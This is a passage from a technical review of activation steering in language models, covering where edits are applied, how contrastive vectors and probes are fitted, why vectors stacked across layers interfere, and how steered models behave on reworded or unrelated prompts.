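# Training objectives for activation steering across layers, and how steered models behave on new prompts

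## What activation steering is and what it means to fit it

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by editing its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output, while it runs. The weights stay the same, so an operator can turn the edit up, down or off without retraining. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) used the technique to make language models less toxic and more truthful, to bring a chosen topic into their text, and to control the style of generated images.

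The main alternatives to activation steering are prompting, which asks for the behaviour in words, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Steering uses few resources compared with fine-tuning. For Gemma2-2B, a small open language model from Google, an edit to every activation in 52 normalisation layers takes up less than a megabyte. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. No form of activation steering produced the wanted behaviour more strongly than the best prompting method without also doing more damage elsewhere.

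### Where an intervention goes

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a few dozen blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

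$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(h).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, a final step turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. Each layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. An edit after block 5 of a 30-block model is therefore part of the input to the 25 blocks that follow, and choosing the edit by looking at block 5 alone ignores what those blocks do with it.

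The residual stream is the most common place to intervene, according to *MetaSteer* (2026), because it is accessible throughout the computation. Interventions there are less specific, however, since a change can affect many later computations. Another site is the attention layer's output, just before or just after the matrix that projects it back to the width of the stream. In the software-testing experiments of *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026), edits just before that projection could be stronger than edits at the MLP output before quality collapsed. A third site is right after a normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size. In 2024 Rodríguez and colleagues got their best toxicity results on Gemma2-2B there. They tentatively suggest that this is because centring and scaling keep the activations within a reasonable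 range.

An intervention, or steering map, is the function that someone applies to the activations at one of these points. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, have a compact way of writing a model with several of them. Cut the frozen model into pieces $f_1, \dots, f_{L+1}$ at the $L$ points of interest, and put a map $T_\ell$ after each of the first $L$ pieces. For an input $x$ the steered output is

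$$f_{L+1}\,T_L\,f_L \,\cdots\, T_2\,f_2\,T_1\,f_1(x).$$

The formula applies its functions from right to left. If every $T_\ell$ is the identity, which returns its input unchanged, the formula gives the original model. Steering at a single layer means that every $T_\ell$ but one is the identity.

### Three forms of the map

Most maps are very simple. Suppose the activation has only two coordinates and equals $(3, 4)$; in a real model it has thousands.

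The oldest and most common form of steering adds a vector to the activation $h$, giving $T(h) = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. If $v = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 2$, the activation $(3, 4)$ becomes $(5, 4)$.

An affine map $T(h) = \omega \odot h + b$ rescales each coordinate and then shifts it, where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. With $\omega = (0.5, 1)$ and $b = (1, 0)$, it sends $h = (3, 4)$ to $(2.5, 4)$. Adding a vector is the special case in which every scale is 1. Rescaling matters because a constant shift moves a whole cloud of activations without changing its width, and on Gemma2-2B toxic and non-toxic sentences produce clouds of different widths.

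The last form is a projection. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the map $T(h) = h - d\,d^{\top}h$ removes the part of the activation that lies along $d$. *Angular Steering* (2025) calls this directional ablation. With $d = (1, 0)$, the activation $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$. Projecting onto $d$ instead keeps only the part along $d$, which is $(3, 0)$.

How steering strength is set depends on the form of steering. The multiplier $\alpha$ has no natural upper limit, and a value that works well for one model or layer can work poorly for another. For a map with a definite target, one can instead blend the original activation with the edited one, $(1-\lambda)h + \lambda T(h)$, where $\lambda = 0$ is no steering and $\lambda = 1$ is the full edit.

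### Fitting: which maps together, and under which loss

Fitting an intervention means setting its parameters using example data. The data usually consist of a source set, which shows the behaviour to move away from, and a target set, which shows the behaviour to move towards. In their 2025 toxicity experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Fitting procedures differ in two decisions.

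Steering at several layers requires deciding which maps to fit together, because maps fitted independently can overshoot the target. Suppose a model has two intervention points, and one coordinate averages 0 on source texts and 2 on target texts at both points because the second layer passes the value on unchanged. Independent fitting uses activations from the unsteered model, where the gap is 2 at each point, so it adds 2 twice. The source average ends up at 4, as far from the target as it started. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds the difference between two average activations, overshoots in this way if applied at every layer. Sequential fitting, as in Activation Transport, fits the first map and then reruns the model with that map in place. No gap remains at the second point, so the second map adds nothing.

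Joint fitting puts all the maps under a single loss. LinEAS, the method of the 2025 paper, minimises

$$\sum_{\ell \le L} \Delta(\xi_\ell, \eta_\ell),$$

where $\xi_\ell$ stands for the steered activations of the source texts at layer $\ell$, $\eta_\ell$ for the unsteered activations of the target texts, and $\Delta$ for a distance between the two sets. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each parameter affects a loss, carries an error at the last layer back to the first map. In the toy model this gains nothing over sequential fitting. It could gain something where later layers distort an early edit in a way that no later map can repair: a sequential procedure has already fixed the early map, while a joint one can weaken it.

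Rodríguez and colleagues also attribute the poor generalisation of earlier methods to fitting layer by layer. This claim needs separate evidence, because overshoot occurs on the fitting data, and correcting it doesn't guarantee better results on new prompts. Fitting the layers jointly can also match the quirks of 32 sentences more closely.

The other decision is where to measure the loss. An activation loss measures how closely the steered activations resemble those of the target texts, on the assumption that the output will change accordingly. An output loss is computed from the text or token probabilities. For instance, in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train a steering vector to make the model assign high probability to responses that mention a given concept. The vector is applied at one layer, but its gradient passes through every layer above, so the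 fit accounts for how those layers process the edit.

"End-to-end" can mean either that the maps are fitted jointly or that the loss is measured on the model's output. LinEAS fits many maps jointly and measures its loss on activations, while Bao and colleagues fit a single vector and measure their loss on the output. If one of two such methods worked better on new prompts, we couldn't tell from that result alone whether the joint fitting or the choice of loss was responsible. Where the steering is applied can also confound the comparison. In the 2025 toxicity comparison, LinEAS was applied after normalisation layers, two of its competitors at the attention output, and CAA on the residual stream.

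### Four kinds of new prompt

"Generalises to new prompts" can mean at least four things. For an intervention that someone has fitted on toxic and non-toxic web comments, they look like this:

| New prompt | Example | What steering should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample from the same distribution | Another comment from the same collection | Reduce toxicity |
| Reworded or re-framed prompt | The same comment in Korean, or after an instruction to play a role | Reduce toxicity |
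| Different dataset for the same behaviour | A prompt that a tester wrote to provoke insults | Reduce toxicity |
| Unrelated prompt | A question about tax law | Leave the answer alone |

Success with one row is weak evidence about the others, partly because a new framing changes the hidden state. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), the effect of even a fixed vector depends on the hidden state and on the computation that follows. An affine map must also extrapolate when activations fall outside the range in the fitting data, because its scales and shifts come from that range.

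In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) found uneven results when they chose one strength per method and then changed only the prompts. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a CAA vector raised the average probability of the target answer in a hallucination test from 0.59 to 0.78. That probability fell to 0.67 under a role-play framing and to 0.49 when the prompt was in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. For refusal, the role-play framing slightly strengthened the effect, from 0.77 to 0.80. Some of the Base64 drop may come from the model misreading the prompt, since a model of this size can read Base64 badly even without steering.

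A new dataset can differ in difficulty as well as wording. Without steering, the model Qwen-1.5B gives toxic continuations to 3% of a sample from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings, and to 23% of the prompts in the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity set. An intervention that looks nearly perfect on the easier set can still leave a lot of toxic output on the harder one.

On unrelated prompts, the best intervention changes nothing. A loss that only pulls source activations towards target activations has no term for such prompts. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), a steering strength learned from that loss alone was near its full value for every input. Without a control set, meaning examples on which the steered model should behave as it did before, the model keeps its ordinary behaviour only by chance.

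### What the scores measure

Toxicity studies usually let the model continue a set of prompts, run a classifier over the continuations, and report the percentage it flags. The choice of classifier affects both this percentage and how much steering appears to reduce it. In 2024, Rodríguez and colleagues scored the same Gemma2-2B outputs in two ways. A dedicated toxicity classifier flagged 4.2% of the unsteered text and 0.56% of the steered text, a 7.5-fold reduction. A general language model acting as judge flagged 13.4% and 4.1%, a reduction of slightly more than threefold.

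Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big),$$

and a value of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Two versions are in use. One runs the steered model on fixed Wikipedia sentences, to see whether it still predicts ordinary prose. The other has a separate, unsteered model score what the steered model wrote. Lower is better in both, though text that keeps repeating one phrase can do well on the latter.

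MMLU is a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%.

These utility measures are necessary because steering can lower toxicity by making the model's output incoherent. In the 2025 comparison, CAA vectors at every layer of DeepSeek-7B reduced the flag rate on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.3% to 0.07%, by far the lowest figure for that model. But perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 8.5 to over 1,000, and MMLU accuracy fell from 48% to 23%, about what guessing would give. The model had stopped producing usable language, so Rodríguez and colleagues treat the result as invalid. With a vector at the middle layer only, the model stayed largely intact, but its toxicity did not fall.

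A good MMLU score is weaker evidence than it seems that steering has preserved a model's abilities, because an MMLU answer can be a single letter. Bao and colleagues tested steering vectors that act on every token, using short versions of MMLU and of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On Gemma2-2B, MMLU accuracy dropped from 54% to 42% and arithmetic accuracy from 79% to 11%. Prompting the model for the same concepts lowered arithmetic accuracy only to 61%. Steering probably hurt arithmetic more than MMLU because the arithmetic problems require several written steps, and the vector disturbs each of them.

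For behaviours with no ready-made classifier, researchers ask another language model to grade the output. A widely used scheme comes from the benchmark AxBench. The judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the target concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. A response full of the target concept but unreadable gets 2, 2 and 0. An ordinary average would give it 1.33; the harmonic mean gives it nothing.

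Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, had a judge grade Llama-8B on MMLU questions while an automatic tool steered the model's style. The score for the requested style rose from 2.8 to 3.3 out of 5, while coherence fell from 4.6 to 2.2 and accuracy from 64% to 46%. Accuracy fell partly because responses that never reached a properly marked answer counted as wrong.

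Steering can harm relevance and fluency more on new prompts even when it raises the concept score just as much, so the concept score alone is not enough to judge whether a vector transfers. Yang and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors for Gemma-2-2B and tested them on instructions in English and then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Steering raised the concept score by about 0.31 points in both English and the new languages. But the loss in relevance grew from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the new languages, and the loss in fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58.

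## Contrastive vectors and probes, fitted separately at each layer

Most later steering methods build on two designs published in 2023, contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention. Both use independent fitting. In their original form, contrastive activation addition edits only one layer, and inference-time intervention edits only 48 attention heads.

### Contrastive activation addition

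Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their vectors from multiple-choice questions. Each question has one answer that shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and one that shows its opposite. CAA then works as follows:

1. Write out each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter.
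2. Run the model on both texts and record the residual stream at the answer letter, at a chosen layer $\ell$.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over all questions.
4. When the model responds to a new prompt, add this average, times a multiplier, at every token position after the prompt.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D} \big[a_\ell(p,c^+) - a_\ell(p,c^-)\big],$$

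where $a_\ell(p,c)$ is the activation for question $p$ followed by letter $c$, and $D$ is the set of questions. The two texts differ in one token, so most of what is particular to the question cancels. The letters leave a mark of their own, since activations for "A" and "B" always fall into separate clusters. That mark cancels too if the answer showing the behaviour is A about as often as B.

Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by testing each one separately on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The steering effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one.

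On the larger model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector failed on this test, as adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Steering mostly preserved general knowledge. On a two-option version of MMLU, the probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Larger multipliers made free-form text worse.

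CAA vectors from neighbouring layers point in similar directions. A vector taken from layer 13 also works at other layers, and at some earlier ones it works even better than at its own, but its effect drops steeply around layer 17. Steering at consecutive layers with a separate CAA vector for each is therefore close to adding the same vector at every layer.

### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) wanted to make models more truthful. They had found that a simple classifier could identify true answers from LLaMA-7B's activations about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model produced them. Inference-time intervention (ITI) tries to close that gap by editing attention heads. Each attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream.

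The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and colleagues paired the questions with true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled examples. For every head they trained a linear probe, a classifier of the form

$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta^{\top} x),$$

where $x$ is the head's output at the last token and $p(x)$ is the estimated probability that the answer is true. Many probes did no better than chance on validation data. The best reached 83.3%. Li and colleagues kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, for each token the model generates, shifted their outputs by

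$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma\,u,$$

where $u$ is a "truthful" direction for that head, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along $u$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. They settled on $\alpha = 15$ after trying a range of values.

Setting $u$ to the difference between the true and false averages worked better than setting it to the probe's own direction $\theta$. Li and colleagues scored each version by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Unsteered LLaMA-7B scored 30.5%. Shifting along the probe direction raised the score to 34.8%, and shifting along the difference of averages raised it to 42.3%, each at its own best strength. They used the difference of averages from then on, so ITI in its default form uses probes to decide where to steer and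 gets the direction in much the same way as CAA.

The best-known result is that ITI raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. On plain LLaMA-7B, with only 5% of the questions available for fitting, ITI reached 43.5%, compared with 49.5% from putting example answers in the prompt and 51.4% from combining the two. With the same vectors and settings, multiple-choice accuracy also rose modestly on two datasets that weren't used for fitting, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

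Li and colleagues also tried editing every head. The score fell to 35.4%, and the best steering strength dropped from 20 to 5. The many small shifts may have added up to too large a change, or the heads with useless probes may have added noise. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why separately fitted vectors interfere

*DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who steer the residual stream usually steer either the single best layer or every layer. When they steer every layer, the vectors affect one another. The toy model of overshoot in the previous section had a layer that copied its input, but real layers change their input, so the argument needs some calculus.

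Let $F$ be the part of the model between two neighbouring intervention points. Because of the residual connection it has the form $F(h) = h + g(h)$, where $g(h)$ is what the attention layer and the MLP add. Suppose an earlier edit has shifted the input by $d$. Looking at one token position and ignoring shifts that arrive from other positions,

$$F(h + d) \approx F(h) + J d, \qquad J = I + \frac{\partial g}{\partial h}.$$

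The matrix $J$ is the layer's Jacobian, whose entries are the rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. The omitted terms grow with the square of the shift's length, so the formula is reliable only for small shifts. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes the same quadratic growth for a closely related expansion.

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual connection, which carries the shift $d$ forward in full. The term $\partial g/\partial h$ is the layer's response, which can strengthen, weaken or rotate the shift. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. When the subtraction came early, the task-specific effect disappeared, which is consistent with the residual connection carrying the shift forward.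 If the first few layers had already turned the vector into something else, subtracting it would have made less difference.

A vector fitted separately at layer $\ell$ adds $\Delta_\ell$, the gap between the source and target averages at that layer in the unsteered model. If the layer before it is also steered, that earlier edit has already moved the activations at layer $\ell$ by $Jd$. The remaining gap is only $\Delta_\ell - Jd$, so the vector overshoots by $Jd$. For example, if the gap is 3 and the earlier edit produces a shift of 2.4, the second vector should add 0.6, which is what sequential fitting would find. The separately fitted vector adds 3 instead, making the total shift 5.4.

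With more layers the error builds up. The gap at one layer is largely the previous layer's gap passed on, so $\Delta_\ell \approx J_\ell\,\Delta_{\ell-1}$. Write $s_\ell$ for the total shift just after the edit at layer $\ell$. Then

$$s_\ell \approx J_\ell\, s_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell .$$

Starting from $s_1 = \Delta_1$, this gives $s_2 \approx 2\Delta_2$, $s_3 \approx 3\Delta_3$, and in general $s_\ell \approx \ell\,\Delta_\ell$. By this formula, the shift after ten edited layers is about ten times the gap it was supposed to close. The small-shift formula breaks down well before that, so the factor of ten only illustrates how fast the excess can grow.

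Normalisation, which comes before each attention layer and MLP, adds a second problem. In the simplest version, without learned scales, the rescaled vector and its Jacobian are

$$N(h) = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad \frac{\partial N}{\partial h} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(I - \frac{h h^{\top}}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates. A small shift therefore counts for less where the stream is long, and any part of it that lies along $h$ has no effect on the rescaled vector. The length of the stream generally grows exponentially with depth, which is why Panickssery and colleagues left the relative lengths of their vectors at different layers alone.

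A large shift reduces the prompt's influence on later layers. Suppose the stream has length 10 and an edit adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The new length is about 14, and after rescaling the original content has 71% of its former size. Ten such edits in the same direction add a vector of length 100, and the original content shrinks to about 10%. Attention layers and MLPs then receive nearly the same input regardless of the prompt. A model in that state would produce little toxic text, but it would also be unable to answer exam questions.

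All this assumes that the vectors point in similar directions once the model has carried them forward, which needn't hold for every kind of vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used vectors trained by reinforcement learning. A vector added at one layer reached the next as an almost uniform shift, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). But further on, the shift was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for those later layers. Vectors like these would not simply add up in one direction. The problem is worse for differences of means because they resemble each other from layer to layer.

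### Every layer against the middle layer

Rodríguez and colleagues compared CAA vectors at every layer with a single middle-layer vector on four models. One of them, DeepSeek-7B, stopped producing usable language with vectors at every layer. Each cell below gives the result without steering, then with the middle-layer vector, then with vectors at every layer. Toxicity is the percentage of outputs flagged on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, the harder prompt collection.

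| Model | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1 / 23.3 / 5.8 | 13.7 / 13.7 / 19.3 | 61.0 / 60.5 / 37.7 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.4 / 14.0 / 2.4 | 14.8 / 14.9 / 23.5 | 53.0 / 51.5 / 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 / 19.1 / 0.3 | 8.5 / 8.7 / over 1,000 | 48.3 / 44.8 / 23.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2 / 22.3 / 9.3 | 10.7 / 10.7 / 12.8 | 74.3 / 73.5 / 48.6 |

Applying vectors at every layer also damaged the other three models. Gemma2-2B's MMLU accuracy fell close to chance, and the two Qwen models lost about a third of their accuracy. The middle-layer vector did little harm, but it reduced toxicity only in Qwen-7B, by about 3 percentage points.

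This is what the derivation predicts, but the comparison doesn't isolate interference as the cause. Both versions ran at strength 1, so Gemma2-2B, with 26 layers, received 26 full-size corrections in one condition and only one in the other. A natural control would steer every layer at a strength of about 1/26. If the model then became less toxic and stayed intact, the problem would be the total size of the shift, and lowering the strength would fix it. If it still broke, the problem would lie in the separate fits themselves. Without that control, the table shows that separately fitted CAA vectors are unsafe to stack at full strength, but not that separate fitting can't work.

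Results from ITI support the narrower point. Rodríguez and colleagues tested a version that shifts activations along the probe direction at the attention output of every layer. These vectors are also fitted separately, yet on Gemma2-2B they cut toxicity from 13.4% to 7.2% and left MMLU accuracy at 52.8%. However, the steering strength was chosen by a search for ITI but not for CAA.

The intervention site probably matters as well. A difference that arises in the residual stream at layer 3 is still present in the gaps at layers 4, 5 and 6, so CAA corrects it again at each of those layers. An attention output is only what one layer adds to the stream, so correcting attention outputs corrects a difference roughly once, apart from what later layers add in response to the earlier edits.

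Results are similarly mixed when several behaviours are steered at once. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) steered at multiple layers simultaneously. The effects on myopia and wealth-seeking were comparable to steering each behaviour alone, but the effects on agreeableness and anti-immigration views were smaller and less stable. The model kept working, but its behaviour became harder to predict.

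The middle-layer vector may have done so little because a shift the size of the natural gap is too small when it happens at only one layer. Shih and colleagues studied this with vectors that make a model carry out a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They compared activations on prompts with correct examples to activations on prompts with shuffled ones. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical difference between these activations in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long in a Llama model.

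Shih and colleagues compared the vectors with copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. The full-length vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the improvement from copying, but less than 2% when scaled down to the natural length. The team had picked one task and one layer per model where steering worked well, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. Still, matching the target average at a single layer clearly doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the target output. A shift many times the natural gap can produce the right answer, at least when the score covers only that answer.

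### How much excess later layers can absorb

The best steering strength is often far from the natural gap, so overshoot isn't always harmful. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models on questions whose answers the models had not known, which made them worse at recalling facts they had known. Llama 3.1 8B answered 17.8% of questions correctly after training on unknown facts only, compared with 33.3% after known facts only. Dimakopoulos and colleagues then tried to undo the damage by steering at the middle layer, using directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features.

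The best single direction brought Llama back up to 23.8%. Its vector was 3.9 times as long as the distance between the average activations of the two fine-tuned versions, the displacement that steering was supposed to reverse. Across twelve vectors in three models, this ratio ranged from 1.9 to 4.1. Dimakopoulos and colleagues write that the extra length did not appear to hurt recall and suggest that layers after the edit may have corrected for it, but they leave measuring any such correction to future work.

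The result has other possible explanations. Dimakopoulos and colleagues chose each strength because it gave the highest accuracy, so their list could not include a strength that hurt accuracy. The ratio also compares only lengths. Fine-tuning moved the activations along many directions, while each vector moves them along one, so a long vector does not necessarily move them too far in the direction that matters.

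Another of their experiments suggests that any tolerance the later layers have for large shifts depends on the direction of the shift. They steered with features that had changed a lot in fine-tuning but had failed their selection test, at a strength similar to that of the successful vectors. They tested 480 combinations of model, feature and sign, and average accuracy fell in 11 of 12 groups.

Direct evidence that later layers compensate for a disturbance comes from research that removes parts of a model. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled one attention layer and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount by which its own output raises the score of the correct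 next token. They replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated text and computed

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where the logit is the score of the correct token. If a head contributed 0.5 and the score fell by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the model made up 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss of a head, so the model did better without it. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation alone. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so normalisation scales up what remains. A steering vector usually lengthens the stream, so normalisation scales it down. This limits the vector's size in the input to later layers, but it also shrinks the prompt's content by the same factor,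 so it hardly counts as repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different account, in which nothing switches on to repair the damage. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They varied the signal in those neurons by a measured dose $\lambda$, where $+1$ is the normal value and $-1$ the value for the opposite verdict, and recorded how much each later component contributed to the verdict. Within that range the contribution followed a straight line,

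$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call those 52 counterweights: as the main signal gets weaker, they oppose the verdict less or start to support it, which looks like repair. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked. That is far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, though the two teams disturbed different kinds of component on different tasks.

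The response was linear up to $\lambda = -1$ and levelled off beyond it. If counterweights respond to steering vectors in the same way, they would offset a constant share of a small excess but a shrinking share of a large one. A model could then keep working under a shift of three or four times the gap, yet break down when vectors are stacked at all 26 or 30 layers. This is an extrapolation from edits to one or two neurons. Counterweights would also offset part of a shift of exactly the right size, which may be another reason the middle-layer vectors achieved so little.

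## Contrastive vectors tested on changed prompts

A steering vector can make a behaviour more likely on average while making it less likely on many individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how often this happens with CAA vectors on new questions from the same datasets and under changed instructions. They steered one layer at a time, so interference between layers can't explain their results.

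### How steerability is measured

Most of the 40 datasets come from the Model-Written Evaluations, for which a language model wrote 1,000 questions on each of more than 100 behaviours. A typical question gives a statement, such as one about working in secret, and asks whether the model would say it. The options are Yes and No, labelled A and B in random order. In other datasets, the options are two full statements. Tan and colleagues fitted a vector on 40% of each dataset, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the rest. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21.

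Let $y_+$ be the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ the other one. The model's leaning on a question is

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-),$$

which is the logarithm of the odds of $y_+$ against $y_-$. Tan and colleagues recorded $m$ at seven steering strengths $\alpha$, from $-1.5$ to $1.5$ in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope is simply

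$$s = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, m(\alpha_k)}{\sum_k \alpha_k^2}.$$

A steerability of 1 means that each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A value of zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative value means it has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan and colleagues call inputs with a negative slope anti-steerable. Later work such as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same slope.

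A dataset's steerability is the average of its questions' slopes, which can hide large differences between questions. If three quarters of the questions have a slope of 2 and the rest have a slope of $-2$, the dataset still gets a fairly good score of 1.

### Reversed effects and answer letters

Steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset, even when the prompt was unchanged. In datasets with a high median, such as the one on willingness to accept a neutral change of goals, the questions formed one broad cluster. They often formed two clusters in datasets with a low median, such as the one on myopia, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. In some datasets the lower cluster had negative steerability, and in several nearly half of the questions were anti-steerable.

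Steering at the wrong layer doesn't explain the weak datasets. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst of them, the best layer was almost always the same. They suggest that the datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, that the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or that one label may cover several behaviours.

Part of the variation comes from the answer format. In the fitting data, A and B marked the behaviour equally often, as did Yes and No, but the vectors still worked better when the answer showing the behaviour had a particular letter or word. They worked better with B for neutral corrigibility, with A for one self-awareness dataset, and generally with Yes rather than No. The choice of letter and the choice of Yes or No explain much of the variance in some datasets and little in others.

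A simple model shows how such a bias produces reversed effects. Suppose a vector raises $m$ by $s$ because of the behaviour and also biases the answer towards B over A by $b$. The total effect is $s + b$ when B is the answer showing the behaviour, and $s - b$ when A is. With $s = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, $m$ rises by 1.5 on half the questions and falls by 0.5 on the other half. The questions split into two clusters, but the average effect is still positive.

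This differs from the familiar tendency of language models to prefer one letter regardless of the question. That tendency shifts $m$ by the same amount at every strength and doesn't change the slope, so correcting the logits for it doesn't help. Balancing the data doesn't help either, since Tan and colleagues had already balanced theirs and still saw the effect. One possible reason is that the same vector is added whichever letter stands for the behaviour. Later layers must combine it with the options in the prompt to raise the right letter, which may be easier for some letters than for others.

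Increasing the steering strength does not help much. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering vectors at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logits, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

### Fitting under one instruction and testing under another

To test generalisation, Tan and colleagues added a sentence encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. For the dataset on whether a model believes it is unobserved, the sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite.

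In two of the four tests, the vector came from ordinary prompts, and the user's message in the test encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, the vector came from prompts whose system message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and the user's message in the test did the opposite. All vectors for a dataset had the same length, so no vector could look better just because it was longer.

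Datasets that steered well under the original prompts mostly steered well under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would be 1 even if every vector lost half its effect. Average steerability fell under the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen.

To separate transfer from the general difficulty of the new prompts, Tan and colleagues divided the effect of the transferred vector by the effect of a vector fitted on the new prompts themselves:

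$$s_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}.$$

Here $v_A$ is fitted under prompt A, $v_B$ under prompt B, and both are tested on $D_B$, the questions under prompt B. A ratio of 1 means nothing was lost in transfer. The ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently under the two prompts, with a correlation of $-0.26$ for Llama and $-0.46$ for Qwen. This relationship is weak but inconvenient, because people usually want steering when the model doesn't already behave as they wish.

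The changes were also mild: the questions still came from the same dataset in the same multiple-choice format.

### Seven ways to write the training prompts

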